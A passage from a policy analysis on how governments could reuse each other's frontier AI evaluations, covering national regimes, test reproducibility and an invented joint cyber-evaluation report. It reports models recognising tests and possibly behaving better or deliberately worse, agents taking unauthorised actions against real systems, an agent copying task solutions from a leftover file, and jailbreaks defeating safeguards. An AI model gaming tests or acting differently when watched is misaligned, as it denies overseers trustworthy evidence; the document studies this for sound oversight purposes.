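Governments do not normally take a model off the market because of a weakness in its safeguards. In 2024 the British and American institutes reported that jailbreaks routinely worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and neither government restricted it. The difference in 2026 was probably what users could do once they got past the safeguards. The Center for American Progress traces the June order back to the announcement of Mythos in April, which raised fears about the model's hacking ability. So an authority that receives only a safeguard result would also need to know how dangerous the model is without its safeguards.

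Foreign governments lost access to the models without seeing the evidence. Read literally, the letter also covered testers at foreign AI institutes, who would have needed a licensed exception to check the finding themselves.

Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a group of organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did this under government pressure and did not want it to become the long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the voluntary programme is really a licensing system. A Just Security analysis counters that courts would quickly stop a mandatory system with no basis in statute. That may be right about the June order, but the letter to Anthropic relied on export controls, and the government might be able to use them again.

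### Auditors that companies hire themselves

The administration has also asked developers to arrange their own checks. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with Trump in September. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the findings.

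The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. But they have set no deadline for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These audits may not help foreign governments much. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without measuring what its models can do, and under the accord, the results go to the company's board.

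### State laws and bills in Congress

American states have mostly required developers to publish their safety practices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, despite the federal government's opposition to state rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The state cannot block the release, but its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a developer ignores its own framework. The state can therefore use the evaluations to help check whether a developer kept its commitments, without having to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

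New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models:

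- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, based on work by independent verification organisations.
- The FRONTIER Act would also rely on such organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a voluntary federal testing programme and override state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

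The original July version of the FRONTIER bill, since revised, shows how easily assessment and appraisal can mix. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a licensed verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days. In that process, the verifier would supply evidence and the government would decide. But the verifier would also judge whether a developer's safety measures were good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An EU joint report on a medicine is not allowed to include that kind of judgement. A foreign authority could use the verifier's test results, but would have to set aside the verifier's judgement if it weighed benefits and risks differently.

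The proposal would let licensed verifiers subcontract specialised parts of their work, so a foreign testing firm might contribute, but the verifier would remain fully responsible. Its summary does not mention foreign evaluations.

### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory powers. It can test any open model and buy access to a released closed one like any other customer. To test an unreleased closed model, it needs the developer's consent, which OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly ready to withhold in September 2026. The government promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024, but the institute still tests by agreement.

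The institute's findings mainly go to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before release, and to ministers, who may use them in decisions on national security. The institute also publishes some findings to warn others. In July 2026, for example, it reported 19 cases across ten test runs in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people, as Schwab and colleagues note. These findings did not require any British regulator to make a decision about the models.

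Because the institute cannot fine a developer or stop a release, developers have less reason to hide problems from it. But it also cannot compel them to keep cooperating when a test becomes inconvenient.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan's AI Promotion Act (2025) also relies on cooperation. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but the Act sets no fines and does not require developers to test models before release. Japan's AI Safety Institute writes evaluation guides and takes part in joint tests, but it is not a regulator.

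Singapore has no general law on frontier models either. Its AI Verify framework helps companies test their AI systems and show customers the results. A government-backed pilot in 2025 paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. These tests usually inform a commercial decision, such as whether a hospital trusts a tool that summarises patient records. They therefore assess the finished application, and another hospital using the same underlying model with different instructions and data might get a different result.

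*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Countries with these weaknesses would gain the most from other authorities' evaluations.

### Where outside work counts

| System | Decision the evaluation informs | Evidence required | Who may produce it | Whether outside work counts |
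|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Whether the developer complies, and whether it must reduce a risk or withdraw the model | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and risk assessments | Developer, external evaluators, AI Office and its experts | Yes, as supporting evidence, but no duty to accept foreign results |
| US: June 2026 order | Which models are covered | Classified hacking tests | Federal agencies | The order has no rule on this |
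| US: export controls on Anthropic | Whether foreign users may have access | Unpublished; reportedly ways around the safeguards | Unpublished | Unknown |
| US: September accord | What a company's board should do about its controls | External audit | Auditor that the company hires | Yes, the audit must be independent |
| California: SB 53 | Whether the developer kept to its framework | Published framework and risk summaries | Developer, with or without outside evaluators | Only federal rules on incident reporting can replace the state's |
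| UK | None by law; advice to developers and ministers | None by law | UK AI Security Institute | Yes, at the institute's discretion |
| Japan | Guidance to companies | No evaluation before release | Developer or government | Yes, at the government's discretion |
| Singapore | None by law; often a customer's choice | Voluntary tests | Companies and testing firms | Yes, if the customer accepts it |

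Most provisions that allow outside work let a developer or regulator choose a private evaluator. Few clauses recognise another government's work, and none of those in force here covers the evaluation of a frontier model.

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a foreign testing body can certify high-risk AI systems, such as some used for biometric identification or in medical devices, if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should seek such mutual recognition agreements, which follow the model of the EU's 1998 agreement with the US. Article 39 does not extend to the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which do not need a certification body's approval.

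California law lets AI developers follow federal rules for reporting incidents instead of the state's. The state's Office of Emergency Services must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict. The provision does not cover evaluations or foreign rules.

Singapore and Japan have each worked with NIST to map their own guidance onto its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A company that follows one framework can see which parts of the other it already covers. The mappings save some paperwork, but they compare procedures and do not require anyone to accept a test result.

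A government can use foreign work without a clause that provides for it. The British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes could start from another country's report, because no statute prescribes what evidence they must use. Many European health authorities had the same freedom before 2025, but some of them still repeated each other's assessments. The AI institutes would have even less reason to rely formally on foreign reports, since they make few decisions that could be based on them.

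The EU has a decision to make and can also share evidence with other governments. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, where this is necessary and trade agreements permit it. The Commission could in principle share a developer's unpublished evaluation report this way, much as the FDA shares its factory inspection reports with European inspectorates.

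## Whether an AI test result holds when another authority reuses it

Even if the Commission shared a developer's evaluation report with a foreign regulator, the regulator would need to know whether the result applied to the model used in its own country. The result might not apply if the first tester put too little effort into elicitation or tested a different version of the model, or if the language or law differs in the regulator's country. It also might not apply if the model detected that it was being tested, or if the result is too old.

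### Elicitation effort

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores depend on the amount of computation testers allow. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, gave six models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. In half the runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right. The table shows how much the average score rose when the team raised the computation limit for each run from the top of the usual range to a much higher level.

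| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

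The mathematics figure is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, since it counted only the best answer in a run of up to 999. An authority that wants to know what an ordinary user gets on the first try would need a different figure from the same data.

Hacking tests are especially sensitive to the token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the longest task a leading model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the longest task in the set at 12 hours. Doubling the limit had barely helped in the institutes' third joint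 exercise, but that was a much smaller change than AISI's twentyfold increase.

A model's success on a test is easier to reuse than its failure, because weak elicitation can hide a skill but not create one. If a model breaks into a test network, a second authority can accept that the model has this ability unless it cheated, for example by finding the solution online.

The best remedy so far is to report a curve of scores at several computing limits. If the curve is still rising at the highest limit, the last score is a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point where extra computing stops helping a model solve new tasks. This would help institutes that cannot afford the largest runs.

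### Version, tools and safeguards

A model's name does not identify which version the testers tested. In 2026 AISI received two checkpoints (saved states of a model in development) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

Test results also depend on the scaffold, the software that runs an agent and gives it its tools. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that switching the scaffold changed results on a software benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Results on simple tests vary much less. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, one model scored between 74% and 80% under different prompts and settings, a spread that chance could explain. Developers' own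 scores on this benchmark also match independent ones.

Many companies host copies of the same open model, and test results can also vary between hosts. Epoch AI ran several open models on the same questions through different hosts and found differences for every model. Some hosts cut answers short, and on one host the setting for reasoning effort had no effect.

Safety scores may depend less on the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Gringras with 62,808 runs, in which the scaffold had little effect on measured safety once the test format stayed the same. But changing the safeguards can alter a safety result directly, and the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before all of its final safeguards were in place. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to state whether safeguards were on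 and which methods they used to bypass them.

Good records solve only part of the problem. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers can update a model without notice, so an organisation that builds on it cannot freeze the configuration it checked. A second authority could check for such changes by rerunning a small part of the original test and comparing the results task by task. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model solved all five times or failed all five times on 80% of the problems. If many of these consistent results change in the rerun, the model or its set-up has probably changed. Hacking puzzles would need more runs, since about half of the easier ones gave mixed results in the third joint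 exercise.

### Language and local context

The institutes' second joint exercise is still the most useful experiment on language. In its most worrying result for reuse, the AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese responses. If all those errors went in the same direction, the measured share of acceptable responses would be wrong by 18.9 percentage points, more than any of the average gains from extra computing above.

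To remedy this, native speakers should grade at least a sample, and the tester should pass on the model's responses along with the grades. A second authority can then regrade the responses under its own law without running the model again. Canada's reading of the copyright prompt showed that such regrading is necessary. But regrading can't fix a badly chosen prompt. A fraud test built around American banks may miss scams that are common in Kenya, even if it is translated perfectly into Swahili.

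### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recognise tests. They asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of AI sessions from tests from 333 records of real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

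This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a difference of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests when they appeared to be observed and when they did not. The paper also notes that models react more to safety tests than to capability tests, and that earlier studies of behaviour used only English. A finding that a model behaves well is therefore harder to reuse than a finding about its skills, especially in another language.

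Sometimes an evaluator issues no result because the model appears to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of how well a leading model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

There is no reliable remedy yet for models recognising that they are being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report any sign that a model voiced suspicion, but warns that a model may be aware without saying so. Evaluators can also measure how recognisable each of their tests is, as Li and colleagues did for 13 benchmarks, and give more weight to the less obvious ones. Researchers have also suppressed the signal of awareness inside a model to see whether its behaviour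 changes, but this requires access to the model's internal workings, which a foreign authority is unlikely to have for a closed model.

### How soon a result expires

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months. The estimate is rough because it relies on few models and only six tasks of eight hours or more.

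If a model solved 30% of a set of tasks in March under recorded conditions, that result remains true despite this growth. But the conclusion that the model is not dangerous can become outdated if the developer updates the model or somebody finds a better way to use it. A claim that it is no more dangerous than its rivals can become outdated even if the model does not change. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set every time, so the set can no longer show how much better the next model is.

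Readers often cannot tell how old a test result is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Of those with full text available, only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Government institutes may report dates more often, and the omission is easy to avoid.

It makes more sense to date each result and list the events that call for a new test than to set a fixed expiry date, because one model may change within weeks while another stays the same for a year. Such events could include an update, new tools or a large fall in the price of computing. Lee and colleagues similarly propose that developers revise a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, after each round of testing rather than write it once.

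### A worked example

Suppose that an institute gives a model 200 hacking tasks and the model solves 60 of them, or 30%. A second government considers 40% a cause for concern. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of all similar tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 6.4 \text{ points}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of tasks solved and $n$ is the number of tasks. The interval runs from 23.6% to 36.4%, safely below the threshold. It is an estimate of what NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls generalized accuracy, the model's performance on the wider range of tasks from which the sample came. But it doesn't account for differences in how others might test the model.

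Now suppose that scores also vary between equally competent testers, with a standard deviation $\sigma_T$ of 5 points, because they choose different prompts, tools and limits. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \sigma_T^2} = 1.96\sqrt{0.00105 + 0.0025} \approx 11.7 \text{ points}.$$

The interval now runs from 18.3% to 41.7%, which includes the threshold, so the second government can no longer rule out that the average competent tester would find cause for concern.

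Repeating the test in the same laboratory would not solve this. ISO's standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994) calls the second error the laboratory component of bias. If the institute's prompts lower the score by four points, they do so in every run, and the average of a thousand runs is also four points too low. Reruns remove little of the first error, because they use the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited reruns would narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%. Cutting the 6.4 points here by 14% would reduce the total margin only from 11.7 to 11.2.

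A second tester helps much more, because $\sigma_T^2$ is divided by the number of testers. If two institutes ran the same 200 tasks and their scores averaged 30%, the margin would be about 9.4 points and the interval would end at 39.4%, just below the threshold. A single institute could not match that margin however many tasks it ran, because extra tasks do not reduce $\sigma_T$, so its margin would stay above $1.96 \times 5 = 9.8$ points.

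Five points is a plausible figure for the variation between testers, but nobody has measured it well. The six pairs of scores from Singapore and South Korea imply about 7 points, or about 2 without the one large disagreement, and both figures include some chance variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that scores from 23 runs of the same 95-task set-up ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Reruns can average out that kind of variation, but two institutes that each ran this test once could easily mistake it for a difference between them.

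The formula also leaves out any error that all testers share. ISO gives the example of a chemical method that never extracts all the sulphur from a sample, so every laboratory's result is too low. If all AI institutes set the same low computing limit, or the model detects the test wherever it runs, their scores may agree and still be wrong. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that closely matching scores do not prove an evaluation trustworthy. Common methods make the institutes' results more alike but could also make shared errors harder to notice, which is a reason to let some institutes test differently.

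### Compared with a clinical trial

The medicine in a clinical trial stays the same from country to country, but patients and existing treatments differ. The trial of trastuzumab deruxtecan used a mix of chemotherapies that did not match English practice, and nobody could rerun it with a different mix for each health service. In AI testing, the system being tested changes, but many of the tasks are the same everywhere, such as exploiting a flaw in a widely used program.

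AI test results are also easier to reuse because other authorities can check and extend them. A second authority with access to the same version of the system can repeat a test for the price of the computing, or add a question that the first authority left out. The assessors of tovorafenib could not run new tests to answer the seven questions for which they had no usable comparison.

Clinical trial results stay relevant much longer than AI test results. Germany decided on trastuzumab deruxtecan in July 2023, and the same trial was still relevant when England reversed its refusal of the drug in September 2026. Few authorities would base a decision about today's AI models on a test from 2023. Trials can also often hide from patients which treatment they are getting, so that expectations do not distort the results, but evaluators have no dependable way to prevent a model from detecting that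 it is being tested.

Another weakness is that a hacking score is only a proxy for harm, whereas longer survival, as measured in a medical trial, matters to patients in every country. AISI ran its simulated attacks on small networks without active defenders, and it does not claim to know how the results would translate to defended networks. Whether a result applies in a country therefore depends on that country's defences, much as the relevance of a trial result depends on its patients, and each authority has to judge for itself how well the test conditions match its own.

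In a trial, the control group goes through the same procedures as the treatment group, so many errors affect both and cancel out in the comparison. An AI institute can get some of this benefit by running a well-known older model through the same test as the new one and reporting the difference. Singapore and South Korea ranked their three models in the same order on each set of scenarios, even where their scores for one model differed by 23 points. Such a ranking would help a government decide whether a new model is more capable than those already on its market, but not whether it has passed a fixed threshold.

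## A joint evaluation report for a frontier AI model, worked through

None of the main jurisdictions has a rule for using another government's evaluation of a frontier model, but researchers and officials have suggested several arrangements. They differ mainly in how much of the evaluation work a government would accept from others.

### Existing proposals

Governments have already agreed to the least demanding form of reliance. In the November 2024 *Mission Statement* of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members planned to share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate". *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes that members first identify which kinds of information they should share.

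Two proposals aim for the second step, common methods. One is the *five-step roadmap*, which also suggests learning from assurance in financial services. The other, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), argues that common methods would let governments build on each other's results. Even rivals could work on these methods together, because better tests are unlikely to make the most advanced models more capable.

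*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) goes further for the EU's AI Office and the UK institute. Under its options, the two could recognise each other's evaluation results and agree on who tests which systems. The UK institute might lead on new test methods, and the AI Office on fitting tests into regulation. Each would still set its own risk thresholds. This is roughly the fourth step, a shared assessment with separate appraisals, and it comes closest to the EU system for medicines. However, the brief cites British and European work on technical standards as its precedent.

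*Safer together* (The Future Society, 2024) would extend mutual recognition to the whole network, so that developers need not repeat tests, and would let institutes specialise. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), to which many Chinese companies and research bodies contributed, suggests starting with joint evaluations and exploring mutual recognition gradually. There is little to build on, since fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the report's survey had fairly stable arrangements for recognising certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing decisions across borders.

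Other proposals do not depend on government institutes for evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. Governments, insurers and customers could then rely on the auditors' conclusions, much as investors rely on audited accounts. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers, regulators and auditors work from one safety case, an idea from aviation and nuclear engineering. In the most ambitious proposal, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would certify each country's regulatory regime, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips.

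These proposals hardly mention medicines. Belfield lists pharmaceuticals among several industries with comparable rules, but none of the proposals appears to draw on health technology assessment. They also largely omit the first step of a European joint assessment, in which each authority states what it needs to know.

### Three authorities and their questions

The following example of a joint evaluation report is this reference's own construction, and the authorities, the model and all the numbers are invented. A developer plans to release a new model in many countries. Three authorities want to know how much it could help with cyberattacks, and each has a different decision to make:

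- A regulator can require the developer to reduce a risk before release.
- A cyber agency has no power over the developer, but decides how urgently to warn hospitals and utilities.
- A procurement office decides whether government departments may use the model.

They state their questions in a fixed form, as European health authorities do with PICO. Each question has a threat scenario (who attacks what), a system configuration, a comparison baseline and an outcome measure.

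| Asked by | Threat scenario | System configuration | Baseline | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Beginner attacks a small company's network | Release version, safeguards on | Best closed model on the market | Share of attacks completed |
| Regulator | Beginner attacks a small company's network | Safeguards off | Best closed model on the market | Share of attacks completed |
| Cyber agency | Beginner attacks a small company's network | Safeguards off | Best open model | Share of attacks completed, cost of each success |
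| Cyber agency | Expert turns a published software flaw into a working attack | Safeguards off | Best closed model on the market | Share of attacks completed |
| Procurement office | Beginner attacks a small company's network, using the national language | Release version, safeguards on | Best closed model on the market | Share of attacks completed |
| Procurement office | Beginner attacks a small company's network | Release version, safeguards on | Beginner with a search engine and no AI | Share of attacks completed |

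In the beginner scenario, the testers give the model a target but no technical advice. In the expert scenario, they also correct it when it gets stuck. "Safeguards off" means a version from the developer that does not refuse requests. Testing with safeguards off and on separates what the model can do from the risk that remains when its safeguards are working. The World Internet Conference also recommends making this distinction.

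The six requests need only four sets of tests. Two of the requests concern a beginner using the model with its safeguards off and differ only in the baseline, so the testers can answer both by running three models through the same tasks. For the request about the national language, the testers reuse the regulator's first set of tasks in translation.

The procurement office's last request also needs human volunteers. Recruiting enough beginners and observing their attempts would take months, so the question stays in the scope and the report lists it as unanswered. The other baselines are easier, because the testers can run one more model through the same tasks.

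### Testing, checking and correcting

Two institutes run the tests, one in the developer's home country and one abroad. In each set of tests, both institutes give every model the same 100 tasks and the same computing limit, but each uses its own software and prompts. The authorities agreed on their questions before the model existed, so the tasks are ready when it arrives.

A third, smaller institute reads a sample of the transcripts and reruns some of the tasks. It finds two runs in which the agent copied the solution from a file the testers had left on the network. The testers remove the file and repeat those tasks.

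The developer then has five days to check the draft for factual errors. It points out that one institute used an outdated version of a safety filter, and that institute repeats the affected tests. The developer also argues that the simulated networks are too easy because nobody defends them. The draft already describes the networks as undefended, and the findings stay the same because this objection is about interpretation. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for audits, in which companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

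### The findings

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI Safety Institute, recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the tests, the methods, the exact configuration, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. The report includes all of these. The main results are the share of attacks each model completed. The first figure in each cell comes from the institute in the developer's home country, and the second comes from the institute abroad.

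| Test | New model | Best closed rival | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, safeguards on, English | 4% / 5% | 3% / 3% | Not requested |
| Beginner, safeguards on, national language | 13% / 15% | 5% / 6% | Not requested |
| Beginner, safeguards off | 42% / 36% | 30% / 26% | 24% / 21% |
| Expert, safeguards off | 61% / 52% | 57% / 55% | Not requested |
| Beginner with a search engine and no AI | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

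The models faced the same tasks, so the testers can compare them task by task. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the new model solved, $c$ the number that only its rival solved, and $n$ the total. The difference between the two scores and its approximate 95% margin of error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{margin} = \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With the safeguards off, the first institute found 18 beginner tasks that only the new model solved and 6 that only the closed rival solved. The difference is 12 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 21.3. The second institute found a difference of 10 points. It recorded lower scores for all three models on this test, perhaps because of its software, but both institutes ranked the models in the same order.

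In the expert scenario, the first institute put the new model 4 points ahead of the closed rival and the second put it 3 points behind. The margins of error are about 10 points, so the report gives both results and concludes that the tests found no clear difference.

The report does not describe any of these results as serious, modest or acceptable, and it makes no recommendation about release. It lists the changes that would make the findings out of date, such as new safeguards or more powerful tools.

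### Three decisions

The regulator allows the release because, with the safeguards on, the new model completed only one or two more attacks per hundred in English than a model already on the market. But the regulator requires the developer to report any widespread way around the safeguards, since the 12-point difference would then matter.

The cyber agency pays most attention to the results with the safeguards off, because it assumes that some attackers will get around the safeguards and that open models will eventually match the new model. It tells hospitals and utilities to install security updates within days rather than weeks. It also runs its own classified test on the national power grid's software, which the joint report did not cover.

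The procurement office postpones its purchase until the developer fixes the safeguards, which let through about three times as many attacks in the national language as in English. The office also has to decide without knowing how well a beginner would do with a search engine, but it knows that nobody has tested this.

The decisions differ partly because the authorities have different powers. But a second regulator with the same powers as the first could still have blocked the release without a new test, for instance if it expected attackers to defeat the safeguards within weeks.

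### Objections with good replies

With eleven public testing bodies instead of three, the list of questions could become very long. The example already takes 1,800 runs, because each of two institutes runs nine combinations of model and test with 100 tasks each. Adding another rival model to all four tests would take 800 more runs, but these mostly require computing time. Adding another threat scenario takes more work, because experts have to write and check new tasks. Authorities could limit the list by accepting only questions that would inform a named decision. According to UK AISI, the French institute gives similar advice to evaluators who are short of resources. Studies with human volunteers would remain expensive, so a joint procedure could probably include only a few.

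Critics could also worry that if all governments rely on one report, they will all make the same mistake. Suppose that each institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability through errors of its own. There is also a 5% chance of a flaw that affects every institute's test, for example because the model recognises that it is being tested. The chance that $k$ institutes all miss the ability is

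$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k.$$

That is 24% for one institute, 8.8% for two and about 5% for eleven. Most of the benefit of repeating the test therefore comes from the second institute, and even eleven national tests would not remove the shared flaw. Only a different kind of test could do that, so it helps if some authorities keep running their own tests, as the cyber agency does in the example. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly suggest that the British and European bodies should sometimes interpret the same results separately when a method is uncertain.

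The procedure has to require the second test, because developers may not arrange one themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives only half marks for replication to the version of Anthropic's framework it reviewed. Anthropic promised to publish key evaluation materials but did not require that outsiders repeat the evaluations.

Developers might also choose lenient evaluators. In the example they cannot, because the authorities appoint the testers, as member states appoint the assessors of a medicine. Where developers hire their own auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.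 These measures are sensible, but a developer may still be able to refuse access to a strict institute. Having authorities appoint the testers therefore solves the problem only where the law requires developers to cooperate.

### Objections with weaker replies

Fewer than 40% of the countries in the World Internet Conference survey had fairly stable arrangements for red teaming and similar tests. A joint report lets several governments share the few qualified evaluators, which is a good short-term solution. In the long run, though, governments that always rely on others may never learn to test models themselves.

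*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the division of work in the network's three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya went from grading responses in Kiswahili to writing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published records do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Since Canada is a high-income country, national income alone does not explain the pattern. The records also do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

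Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. The example only partly follows this advice, because the third institute has access but doesn't lead any part. Rotating the roles would train the institutes better but might slow down the first few reports.

Accreditation could increase the number of private testers, but it cannot quickly produce people who know how to test a model's hacking ability. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several levels of certification and endorsements for specialist fields. Canada is spending $50 million to expand its AI Safety Institute and is developing an AI certification, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*.

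**Release schedules often leave evaluators very little time.** *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a specialist testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest time frame it describes is more than 20 working days. That would probably be enough for the example, because the authorities have already settled the questions and the institutes have already tested the rival models.

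A week would be enough only for first results. The institutes could publish these before the release and the checked report later, but each authority would need rules that let it use both. German rules excluded the joint report on tovorafenib from the national assessment because it appeared a few weeks too late. Longer tests also take up developers' staff time and can delay a release, so few developers are likely to offer a month voluntarily.

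**Classified tests and findings.** Governments have to keep some tests and results secret. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. The joint report could likewise have a public version, a restricted annex and a separate list of vulnerabilities for the developer. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) also argues that the two institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case.

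This works for details such as the wording of a jailbreak, but it works badly when the main finding is secret, as it may be under the classified American process for testing hacking ability. A government outside the trusted group would then have to accept the conclusion without being able to check it, and many may refuse. The public version should at least mention that a restricted annex exists and which threat scenario it covers, so that readers do not mistake a secret result for a missing one.

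**Limited model access.** Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. At the middle level, they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words. At the highest level, they can inspect and retrain the whole model. The example needs only the lowest level plus the version without safeguards, but deeper access might reveal abilities that ordinary requests do not.

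Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could limit the risk of leaks with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries already use. These measures make granting access safer but do not oblige developers to grant it.

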